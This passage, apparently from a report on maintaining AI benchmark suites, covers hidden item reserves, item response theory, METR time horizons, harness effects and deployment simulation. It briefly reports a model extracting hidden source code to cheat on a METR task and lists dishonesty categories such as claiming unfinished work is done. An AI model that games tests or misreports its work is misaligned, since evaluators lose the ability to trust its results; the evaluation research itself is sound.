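A test maker can instead write more items than it needs and store the rest. If the pharmacy writes 600 items, uses 400 and replaces 40 each quarter, its reserve of 200 lasts five quarters. The pharmacy has to pay for the reserve items long before it uses them, and they can go out of date in storage. Each item also stops being secret when it is first used, because the harness sends it to the provider of the model under test.

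The most ambitious plan for managing a hidden reserve is for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. AILuminate tests whether chatbots give harmful responses in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first full version, which has 24,000 prompts, half of them secret. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts for every hazard. One is a practice set, which developers can get on request, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons keeps the other set confidential and uses it for official grades. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

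In April 2026, MLCommons announced a "Continuous Prompt Stewardship System" for deciding when to use the reserves and how to refill them. The table compares what version 1.0 had with what the announcement adds.

| | AILuminate v1.0 | Announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Reserve prompts available | Measured performance of each prompt decides when it goes |
| Balance | 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set | Fresh calculation of coverage, difficulty and variety of language after every change, with orders for new prompts to fill gaps |
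| Writers | Three main contracted suppliers | Staff, volunteers from member organisations, approved members of the public and hired specialists |
| Human review | As needed | Qualified reviewers for unclear cases, and a published figure for the share of prompts that people have checked |
| Provenance | Some details from suppliers, such as original language | A record of who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why MLCommons included it |

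The right-hand column was still largely a plan in April. MLCommons said it was building the first working parts during 2026 and did not report any completed rotation. It promised a technical paper with the criteria for selecting prompts but does not appear to have published one by early October. Without those criteria, outsiders can't tell how far a prompt's performance must fall before MLCommons replaces it.

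MLCommons's agreements with model providers do seem to be operating. Thousands of harmful requests would normally trigger a provider's defences against abuse, so MLCommons arranges for providers to let its test prompts through. But the provider then knows which requests belong to a test and could in principle handle them differently.

Rebalancing matters because easy prompts are not spread evenly across subjects. Suppose models have learned to refuse almost every request about violent crime, and MLCommons retires 600 of those 1,000 prompts but only 50 of the 1,000 on medical and legal advice. Without rebalancing, advice would unintentionally count for more than twice as much as violent crime in the overall grade. The planned system would detect the gap and order new prompts on violent crime that are harder to recognise.

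Better provenance records would help to establish whether people wrote all the existing prompts. The announcement describes all 24,000 as "human-authored", but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to write material. Ghosh and colleagues report that suppliers had to state whether a model had generated or translated any part of a prompt, so MLCommons presumably has the information to resolve this.

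The wider group of writers should produce more varied prompts, but it also creates a conflict of interest. MLCommons' members include companies that build models, and under the plan their employees could write secret prompts for a test of their employers' models. The announcement describes how contributors would qualify but includes no rule for this conflict. A simple rule would be to exclude a company's prompts when grading its own models.

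### Item response theory as a retirement trigger

To decide when a prompt is worn out, MLCommons plans to use item response theory, a statistical method from school and professional exams. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability $t$ passes an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(t-b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination $a$ is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. In a safety test, passing means responding safely, so "ability" is the model's tendency to do so.

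The formula also gives the amount of information that an item provides about a test-taker's ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

The information is largest when $P$ is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. If an item has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, a model of ability 0 passes it half the time, so the information is $2.25 \times 0.25 = 0.56$. A model of ability 3 passes it 98.9% of the time, so the information is only 0.024, about 23 times less.

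If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of that total. A hundred such items measure a model of ability 0 with a standard error of 0.13, but for a model of ability 3 the error is 0.64. The test maker would need about 2,300 of these items to measure the stronger model as precisely as 100 measure the weaker one, whereas 100 items with a difficulty of 3 and the same discrimination would be enough.

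A test maker could turn this into a retirement rule as follows:

1. Run all current models on all items and record which items each model passes.
2. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item and the ability of every model.
3. Calculate how much information each item gives at the abilities of the models that people now want to compare.
4. Mark an item for review if its information falls below a chosen minimum, such as a tenth of its peak.
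5. Replace it with a reserve item in the same category whose difficulty is closer to those abilities.

Under this rule, the example item would be due for review when the models' ability reached about 2.4, where they would pass it about 97% of the time.

The same model can help detect leaks. A model of ability 0 has only a 5% chance of passing an item with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$. If six of the next ten models at that level pass it, while their results on other items stay as expected, the item has probably leaked or its subject has become part of normal training.

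The fifth step is hard because nobody knows how difficult a reserve item is until it has been tested on some models. Testing it on a commercial model would reveal it to the provider. The test maker could instead run open-weight models on its own computers, but these may be weaker than the models it most wants to test.

The bigger obstacle is the small number of models tested. Thousands of people may sit a professional exam, but when MLCommons released its public sample of prompts, it had published AILuminate reports on only 13 systems. If 12 of 13 models pass an item, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate runs from about 67% to 99%, so the item could be very useful or almost useless. Models from one developer also tend to make the same mistakes, so their results provide even less evidence. MLCommons could run the prompts on many older and open models, or estimate difficulty for groups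 of similar prompts, but it would be unwise to retire single prompts based on the results of a dozen models.

Grading errors can also hide a worn-out item. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test of whether people can get round a model's safeguards, in which the automatic grader marked 37.9% of acceptable responses as violations. With a grader like that, an item on which every model behaved safely would show a pass rate of about 62%, and a rule based only on pass rates would keep it. Item response theory does better because the item's estimated discrimination will be close to zero if the false failures are unrelated to how safe a model is.

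However, an item can also have low discrimination because the right verdict is unclear, and such items may cover the cases where a safety test is most needed. MLCommons says most benchmarks either keep these items with unreliable scores or quietly drop them. It cites a 2026 study by Messing in which disagreement between graders over particular items accounted for 44% to 61% of all variation in safety measurements. This is a good reason to send low-discrimination items to human reviewers before retiring them, as MLCommons plans to do with unclear cases.

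### LiveSecBench and updates from real events

*LiveSecBench* is a safety benchmark for Chinese-language models that takes some of its material from public incidents. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used its second release, from December 2025, to rank 57 models. That release has 852 questions on public safety, fairness, privacy, truthfulness and mental health.

Each question starts from a seed, such as a public incident or a report from users. A language model identifies what the person in the seed was trying to achieve, then writes new versions that keep the aim but change the setting, victim or method. For example, if a pharmacy chatbot revealed a customer's prescriptions to a caller claiming to be her husband, new versions might involve an employer or a landlord. A second model checks whether each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in a target model, and people do a final audit.

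This lets one incident produce many items with little effort, but it has the same weakness as Dynabench. The makers keep a prompt if the target model fails on it, so the collection is skewed towards that model's faults.

Events determine what the tests cover, but new versions still come out on a schedule. Li and colleagues scheduled the next version for March 2026, with new tests for image generation and AI agents. An incident in early January would therefore have taken more than two months to affect a model's published ranking. A developer with its own suite could add a test on the day of the incident.

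Li and colleagues also remove questions that most mainstream models reliably pass. That makes sense for their ranking, which uses head-to-head comparisons to show which models are safer than others. But the ranking doesn't show how often any model gives a harmful response, and measuring that requires the easy questions too.

### Safety items that every model passes

An item's information measures how well the item separates the models on the market, not how much harm a failure would do. If every model responds well to a message from a customer who has taken a whole packet of paracetamol, the formula gives that item almost no value. Yet the item costs almost nothing to run, and the next version of a model might fail it after its developers trained it to refuse less often. The pharmacy would want to know about such a failure before the release.

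Items that models pass are also the evidence that failures are rare. AILuminate gives its top grade to systems that violate its standard in at most 0.1% of responses, or 12 in 12,000. If several models reached that grade, almost every prompt would provide very little information, and a strict retirement rule would remove nearly the whole test. But to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, a model needs to pass about 3,000 randomly chosen, independent items with no failures, so a test containing only the 50 hardest prompts could not show this.

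A suite can both compare models and catch regressions if its owner divides it in two. One part changes often and contains difficult items for comparing models. The other is more stable and tests behaviour that every release must show. Capability tests move to the stable part when they become regression tests. The owner would still remove an item from that part if its answer went out of date or it repeated other items.

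If every model passes an item, the models may also have learned its wording without learning the behaviour, as can happen with published safety prompts. The pharmacy can check for this by testing the models on newly written messages about the same kind of overdose.

### How BenchRisk scores longevity

MLCommons supports its case for AILuminate with scores from BenchRisk, a project that rates benchmarks on how well they reduce the risk of misleading users. One of its five ratings is for longevity. MLCommons reports a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 among 26 benchmarks and a score of 75 for AILuminate, although the individual scores that McGregor and colleagues published give a median of 5.5. Six benchmarks scored zero, and only one besides AILuminate scored above 28.

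These scores are expert judgements about a benchmark's practices, not measurements of how long it stayed useful. McGregor and colleagues listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and its risk is the product of the two. For example, they gave a severity of 0.8 to the danger that developers can run a test as often as they like. They judged that AILuminate's restrictions on access reduce the likelihood by 0.7, so the risk falls from 0.8 to $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$. The difference of 0.56 counts towards AILuminate's score. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and gets no points for this failure.

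Reviewers don't always agree on which precautions a benchmark has taken. When five members of the team separately scored BBQ, a test of social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which counts as moderate.

BenchRisk has close ties to AILuminate, although MLCommons calls BenchRisk "independent". Six of BenchRisk's eleven authors are also authors of the AILuminate paper. BenchRisk grew out of MLCommons' working groups, where its first list of failures came from problems with AILuminate's predecessor. AILuminate's developers then set out to fix those problems, so AILuminate was likely to score well on them in BenchRisk. For three of the benchmarks, apparently including AILuminate, the benchmark's own authors entered the scores and BenchRisk's authors confirmed them.

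McGregor and colleagues mark the benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk, publish their materials so that others can challenge the scores, and acknowledge that their method probably introduces bias. They argue that this bias could hurt early benchmarks such as AILuminate as well as help them. The large gap in longevity also reflects a real difference, since most of the other benchmarks publish everything. But a score of 75 is better read as a detailed self-assessment than as outside confirmation.

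There is little evidence yet that a high longevity score predicts a long useful life. McGregor and colleagues compared how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress up to mid-2024 was slowest on the private version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, the only one with a high longevity score, but they say that seven benchmarks are far too few to draw conclusions. The makers of ARC-AGI also came to suspect that competitors had overfitted to the private puzzles after about 10,000 evaluations over four years. BenchRisk's list covered unlimited testing but not a very large, finite number of tests, and McGregor and colleagues have since proposed adding that case.

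### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Hiding items makes it harder for developers to train on them, by accident or on purpose. Hiding the grader also matters, because a developer who had AILuminate's grader could run every response through it and block those it would count as violations. The product would then get a perfect score even though the grader missed some harmful responses. Secrecy cannot stop models from genuinely getting better at a test, which may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues found that the few private benchmarks they studied saturated about as much as public ones.

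The main drawback of a hidden test is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Researchers with no connection to MMLU found wrong answers in its answer key because they could read the questions. Only the owner of a hidden test can find such errors, and the owner may not be keen to look.

AILuminate's public sample offers a partial remedy. MLCommons released 1,200 of the practice prompts, and the practice and official sets came at random from the same pool. If the 1,200 are also a random selection, outsiders can use them to estimate the quality of the unpublished prompts. If they found that 10% were faulty, the 95% interval for the whole pool would run from about 8% to 12%. But the sample stops representing the official set as new prompts rotate in, so MLCommons would have to release a small random sample of the current set with each new version and replace those prompts. Publishing only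 retired prompts would avoid the extra replacements, but they would be a poor guide to the rest because they were retired for no longer working.

Controlled access is another option. For the jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues published the grading rules and the grader's error rates, but restricted the prompts and the grader's exact configuration to authorised auditors and researchers. They argue that verification should involve independent review as well as the developer's word. The reviews so far include one by an MLCommons member organisation, which checked how the team had implemented the attacks. An auditor that was not an MLCommons member and had no model in the test would provide stronger assurance.

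A test maker can also publish results without publishing the items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for releasing results item by item. From a table of which numbered prompts each model passed, outsiders could fit the item response model themselves and check whether the test still separated the best systems. But detailed results can also help developers overfit, as Allouah and Duchi's attacks on archived leaderboards showed. The test maker could reduce this risk by releasing a prompt's results only after the prompt has left the official set.

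## Comparing scores across versions of a suite, and retiring tests

Replacing items makes a suite more useful for testing the next model but makes its scores harder to compare with those of earlier models. If the pharmacy chain never changes its 400 items, it can plot five years of scores on one chart, but the items will leak, go out of date and become too easy. If it replaces all 400 and the score falls from 80% to 78%, nobody can tell whether the model got worse or the questions got harder.

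### Linking two versions with anchor items

Suppose the pharmacy keeps 100 of its items unchanged in version 2. An older model scored 80% on version 1, and a newer one scored 78% on version 2. On the 100 shared items, called anchor items, the older model scored 75% and the newer one 85%. So the newer model is probably better, and version 2 is probably harder.

To estimate how much better, an analyst can convert the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of passes divided by failures. Percentages are awkward for this because a 10-point gain is possible from 75% but not from 95%. On the anchors, the gain is

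$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.73 - 1.10 \approx 0.64$$

The older model's 80% on version 1 is 1.39 in log-odds. Adding 0.64 gives 2.02, so the newer model would probably have scored about 88% on version 1. Subtracting 0.64 from the newer model's log-odds on version 2 suggests that the older model would have scored about 65% on that version.

These estimates assume that the newer model improved equally on the anchors and on everything else. The anchors should therefore have the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the whole suite. If the pharmacy kept only questions about single medicines as anchors, the link would not measure progress on combinations.

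A link based on a hundred anchors is also imprecise. If the two models' results on them have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gain is about 0.26, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 1.14. The newer model's estimated score on version 1 could be anywhere from 82% to 93%. Errors build up when an owner links version 1 to 2, then 2 to 3, and so on. After four links with this standard error, the combined standard error would be about 0.52 if the errors are independent.

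### Leaked and outdated anchors

Anchors stay in use longest, so they have the most time to leak. Suppose the newer model is no better than the older one, but has memorised 40 of the 100 anchors. It passes those 40 and 75% of the other 60, for a total of 85. The apparent gain of 0.64 then comes entirely from the leak, and the link spreads the error to every comparison between the two versions.

An outdated anchor, by contrast, usually makes the link understate a newer model's progress, because a model that gives the current answer is marked wrong.

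The owner can look for both faults by calculating the gain separately for each anchor or small group of anchors. If most show little change but a few go from frequent failure to certain success, those few need checking before they count towards the link. This works only while most anchors are sound. If all of them leaked, their gains would be similar, so none would stand out and the link would be wrong.

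### Rerunning old models: METR's Time Horizon 1.1

The simplest alternative is to run the old models on the new suite. This requires no anchors, but it becomes impossible once providers withdraw those models.

METR's measurements of time horizons show how much this matters. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53, leaving 102 of the original tasks unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

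METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some needed a different way of calling tools, and some had never been close to the state of the art.

The new suite changed the estimates for older models as well as recent ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was therefore about 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite (about four doublings) and about 59 times as long on the new one (nearly six). Across all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

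METR also reported a trend back to 2019, which had a doubling time of 196 days under both versions. But it had no new values for the first three models in the trend, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old values in both calculations. This makes the agreement weaker evidence that the trend is stable.

METR changed its harness at the same time, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It ran some models on both suites under both harnesses, which makes it possible to separate the effects. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

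| Harness | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The choice of harness hardly mattered on the new tasks, but on the old ones o3 did better under Vivaria, and the difference in its task scores was statistically significant. METR needed these extra runs to show that most of the change in its published values came from the tasks and from random variation.

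A time horizon still needs linking, even though its unit, human working time, comes from outside the suite. Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the result depends on which one-hour tasks the suite contains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for models hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

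### A correction that changed no tasks

On 3 March 2026, METR lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% without changing a single task or rerunning a model. METR (2026) explains the mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software had penalized large values of $\beta$, which made all the curves too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon. A shallow curve that fits the model's many successes on those tasks has to cross 50% at a longer task time, where there are few tasks to correct it.

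In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results were strictly better. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for this model that varied by a factor of about 1.5.

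METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Without the few public tasks in the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on some public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

METR tracks these results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists the correction in a dated log. But the suite kept the name Time Horizon 1.1 after the correction, so a reader who finds a value with that label also needs to know when METR calculated it. In a copy of the page from May, the explanatory text still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the value from the first version.

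The larger suite soon ran short of hard tasks too. METR (2026) described it as "now nearly saturated" in its February progress report, and from May the tracker carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of these useful. The January update showed that the mix of tasks can change the trend, so comparisons between the November values and earlier ones need the same care.

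### FrontierMath before and after its correction

The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The first score is from the original 50 problems, and the second is from the 43 that remained after the June 2026 correction.

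If 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, the same share as in FrontierMath as a whole, about 29 of the 50 were sound. A model that solved all 29 and never matched a faulty answer would have scored about 58% before the correction.

The launch score of 5% would then correspond to at most about 9% of the sound problems, so the correction explains very little of the rise to 97.6%. The correction matters much more for stronger models. A model that scored 50% before it might already have solved 25 of the 29 sound problems, or 86%. If that model scored 86% on the new version, a chart that joined the two scores would show a 36-point gain even though the model had not changed.

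If one of these corrections changes only the answer key, the evaluator doesn't need to rerun the model, because a program can compare the model's saved response with the new key. This is a good reason to keep every response as well as every score. The evaluator does need to rerun the model if the question changed, because the old response answers a different question.

The corrected version did not stay useful for long either. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September, three months after releasing it.

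### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark that stays useful for only a year can't track five years of progress, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single items. It estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Two benchmarks don't need to share any questions, because models tested on both link them.

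Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark, model B scores 90% on the old benchmark and 20% on a new one, and model C scores 60% on the new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is 2.20 log-odds above A, and C is 1.79 above B. C is therefore 3.99 above A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common. We would expect C to score about 98% on the old benchmark.

The result depends heavily on B. If contamination had raised B's old score from 80% to 90%, B's true lead over A would be 1.39, and the estimated leads of B, C and every later model linked through B would be 0.81 too large. A single wrong score distorts the results less when many models and benchmarks overlap. The method still assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in mathematics, coding and everything else.

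New data can also change old values, because the analysis estimates everything together. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a value of 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one. The change is tiny, but anyone who quotes a value from the index should also give the table's date.

The choice of models can matter more. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to examine how fast the company's models were improving. It found that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had previously reported 1.7 times. METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy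 to check.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) combines 452 public benchmarks by treating each as a series of contests between pairs of models. The model with the higher score wins each contest, and the wins determine a rating like a chess player's. This avoids comparing percentages from different tests, but it ignores the size of each win, so a 1-point lead counts as much as a 30-point lead.

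### One model under two harnesses

Scores can differ greatly even when the items, the model and the date are the same. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The Provider Adapter harness includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

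Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' scores on the Standard harness, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with software that suits it, so it is more relevant to someone who will use Astra with that software or who wants to know the limits of its abilities. Comparing the 99.9% with another model's Standard score would credit Astra with 37.2 points that came from the change of harness.

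A change of harness can even reverse a ranking. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested models on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, which asks an AI agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. With a harness called CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 20. With a different harness, OpenCode, and a higher reasoning setting for GPT-5.4, Opus solved 32 and GPT-5.4 solved 33.

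### What a version record should contain

In each of these cases, a reader needed to know something besides the name of the test and the score. An owner can keep this information in a short record for each version. The pharmacy's might look like this:

| Field | Entry for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 March; first used for the April release |
| Items | 40 removed, 40 added and 12 reworded, each listed by number |
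| Reasons | 25 removed items leaked, 9 were out of date and 6 had unclear criteria |
| Grader | New rubric accepts doses in millilitres; grading model and its version |
| Harness | Software version, tools, time limit and three trials per item |
| Calculation | Formula and code used for the overall score |
| Overlap | Current model scored 90% on version 1 and 84% on version 2 |
| Approval | Who proposed each change and who accepted it |

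The overlap entry is the most valuable for later comparisons, so the pharmacy should obtain it by running the current model on the new version of the suite before the provider withdraws that model.

The grader entry must also include the rule for handling cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so two evaluators could run the same version of a suite and report very different results.

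*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends storing the original item and the exact input the model received as separate records, along with the model's settings, response and score. With these records, an analyst can apply a corrected answer key to old responses or calculate a new link between versions from the anchors that still look sound. The paper also recommends that evaluators share each item's history of use and any reports that it has leaked.

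### When to retire a test

Retiring a test can mean that its owner stops using it to compare new models, stops running it, or removes its old results. It is often sensible to stop using a test to compare new models, but almost never sensible to remove its old results, because they are still evidence about the old models and later users may need them to check a link between scores on different versions of the suite.

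What to do with a faulty test depends on the fault. A saturated or leaked test can still serve as a regression test. A test with a few wrong answers needs a corrected version. If the faults are so common that a score no longer separates good models from lucky ones, the owner should stop using the test in decisions until someone repairs it.

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified for SWE-bench Pro before it had audited the replacement as thoroughly, and five months later it had to drop SWE-bench Pro too. A suite's owner should audit the new test to the same standard before retiring the old one, and use both for a while. Epoch AI kept its SWE-bench Verified page online with a warning, which is a good way to preserve the historical record.

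Nadgir and colleagues object more broadly to the habit of replacing a test as soon as models reach its ceiling. They examined the hardest level of CORE-Bench after agents had nearly mastered it and found errors in 15 of its 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some tasks, an agent could read the answer from an existing file without reproducing anything. These faults had been hard to find earlier because weaker agents did not get far enough to encounter them. The researchers repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones to produce the 39-task version described above.

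The repaired test was still saturated. The best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%, a difference of one task. But the test could also measure how well agents judged their own answers. In repeated runs of five agents, the average pass rate was 93%, but the agents' average stated confidence was only 32.1%. Their confidence was also no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it would not help a user decide which results to check.

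A saturated test is also useful for comparing what agents cost, because the comparison is fairest when they all complete the same work. The researchers also ran a small randomised trial with 20 papers and found that people worked about twice as fast with an agent. But the trial used new papers and human participants, so it is a stronger argument for studying the skill further than for keeping the old test. Once a test is saturated, safety evaluators can no longer use it to put an upper limit on a model's abilities, and none of these measures restores that limit.

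### Who may change a suite

The people who know a suite best are often the developers of the model that the suite tests. Suppose the chatbot fails the question about paracetamol for a four-year-old, and the failure blocks its release. The developers say the criteria are unclear and remove the item, and the chatbot then passes the suite. They may be right about the criteria, since careful audits often find that the test was at fault. But they would have had no reason to examine the item if the chatbot had answered it correctly.

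If a team checks only failures, almost every correction it makes will raise the score. Nadgir and colleagues avoided this by also inspecting successful attempts for agents that had reached the right answer without doing the work. The pharmacy can avoid it too by having pharmacists review a random sample of passed items along with the failed ones, without telling them which model failed which items.

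The pharmacy could apply changes to the suite only from the next release, so that the current candidate has to meet the requirements that existed when testing began. If an answer key is clearly wrong, someone outside the development team could approve an immediate correction, and the record would show the result before and after it. Nobody should be able to retire a safety test while the current candidate is failing it unless an independent reviewer agrees that the test is unsound.

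Automatic rules can also reward a developer for dropping a test. Hudson weights each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates the top models, how many recent models have a published score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark rated 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. The method reduces the influence of saturated tests while keeping their old results. But developers publish many of these scores themselves, so if several stop reporting a test they do badly on, the second and third numbers fall and the test loses weight even though it still separates the models well. The rule would also give almost no weight to a safety test that every model passes.

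### Official guidance on updating evaluations

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations regularly assess whether their measures are still appropriate and update them. It also recommends that these reviews involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. This supports separating the people who build a model from those who approve changes to its tests.

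The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about when a developer must reassess a model. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, and to update the report if they have good reason to think the model's safety case has been materially weakened. Examples include serious incidents, major changes in how people use the model, and developments that undermine the validity of earlier evaluations or greatly improve the available methods. For their most capable models, signatories also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

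If a safety case relied on a leaked or badly flawed test, the signatory could therefore have to revise its assessment of a model already on the market. Neither document prescribes anchor items, overlapping runs or a format for version records, so developers and evaluators have to choose those themselves.

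## Replaying past conversations through a model before release

A well-maintained suite can show that a new model is better than the old one at whatever the suite tests, but not how often the model will go wrong once people use it, because the items are not a random sample of real use. The pharmacy chain has deliberately filled its suite with difficult questions, so a failure rate of 2% on the suite could correspond to one failure a day among its customers or one a year.

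A replay test starts from real conversations instead. The pharmacy takes 100,000 recent conversations with its current chatbot and cuts each one off after a customer's message. The new version then writes the next response, which is never sent to the customer. If the grader finds a wrong dose in 12 of these responses, the pharmacy can forecast a rate of about 12 per 100,000 after release.

OpenAI calls its version of this test "deployment simulation". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with how ChatGPT models behaved after release.

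### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
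4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the grader for each kind and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The graders have to stay the same between the fourth and fifth steps. If the pharmacy made its dose grader stricter in the week of the release, the measured failure rate would rise even if the chatbot had not changed.

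The method simulates only one response per conversation, so it can't show how a customer would have reacted or how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content, such as hate or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work that the model has not done.

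### Predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, built from real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It therefore has the same bias as questions people write to defeat a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the test do not represent average use. But the test could still predict whether a problem will become more or less common, and Williams and colleagues compared it with the simulation on that task.

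The comparison covers nine categories of unsafe content across three model changes, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test gave the same score every time and couldn't predict a change in either direction. This saturation is a fault in the test, but a few harder prompts might fix it. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

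Only the simulation was right in five of the 13 cases, and there were no cases where only Challenging Prompts was right. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-zero split in the simulation's favour would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The true probability is probably somewhat higher, because the same few categories appear repeatedly.

A developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results for all 27 cases better reflect what it would experience. In those cases, the simulation got the direction of the change right 20 times (74%) and Challenging Prompts did so 16 times (59%). Many of the additional cases involve changes so small that the direction hardly matters.

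### The forecast that nothing changes

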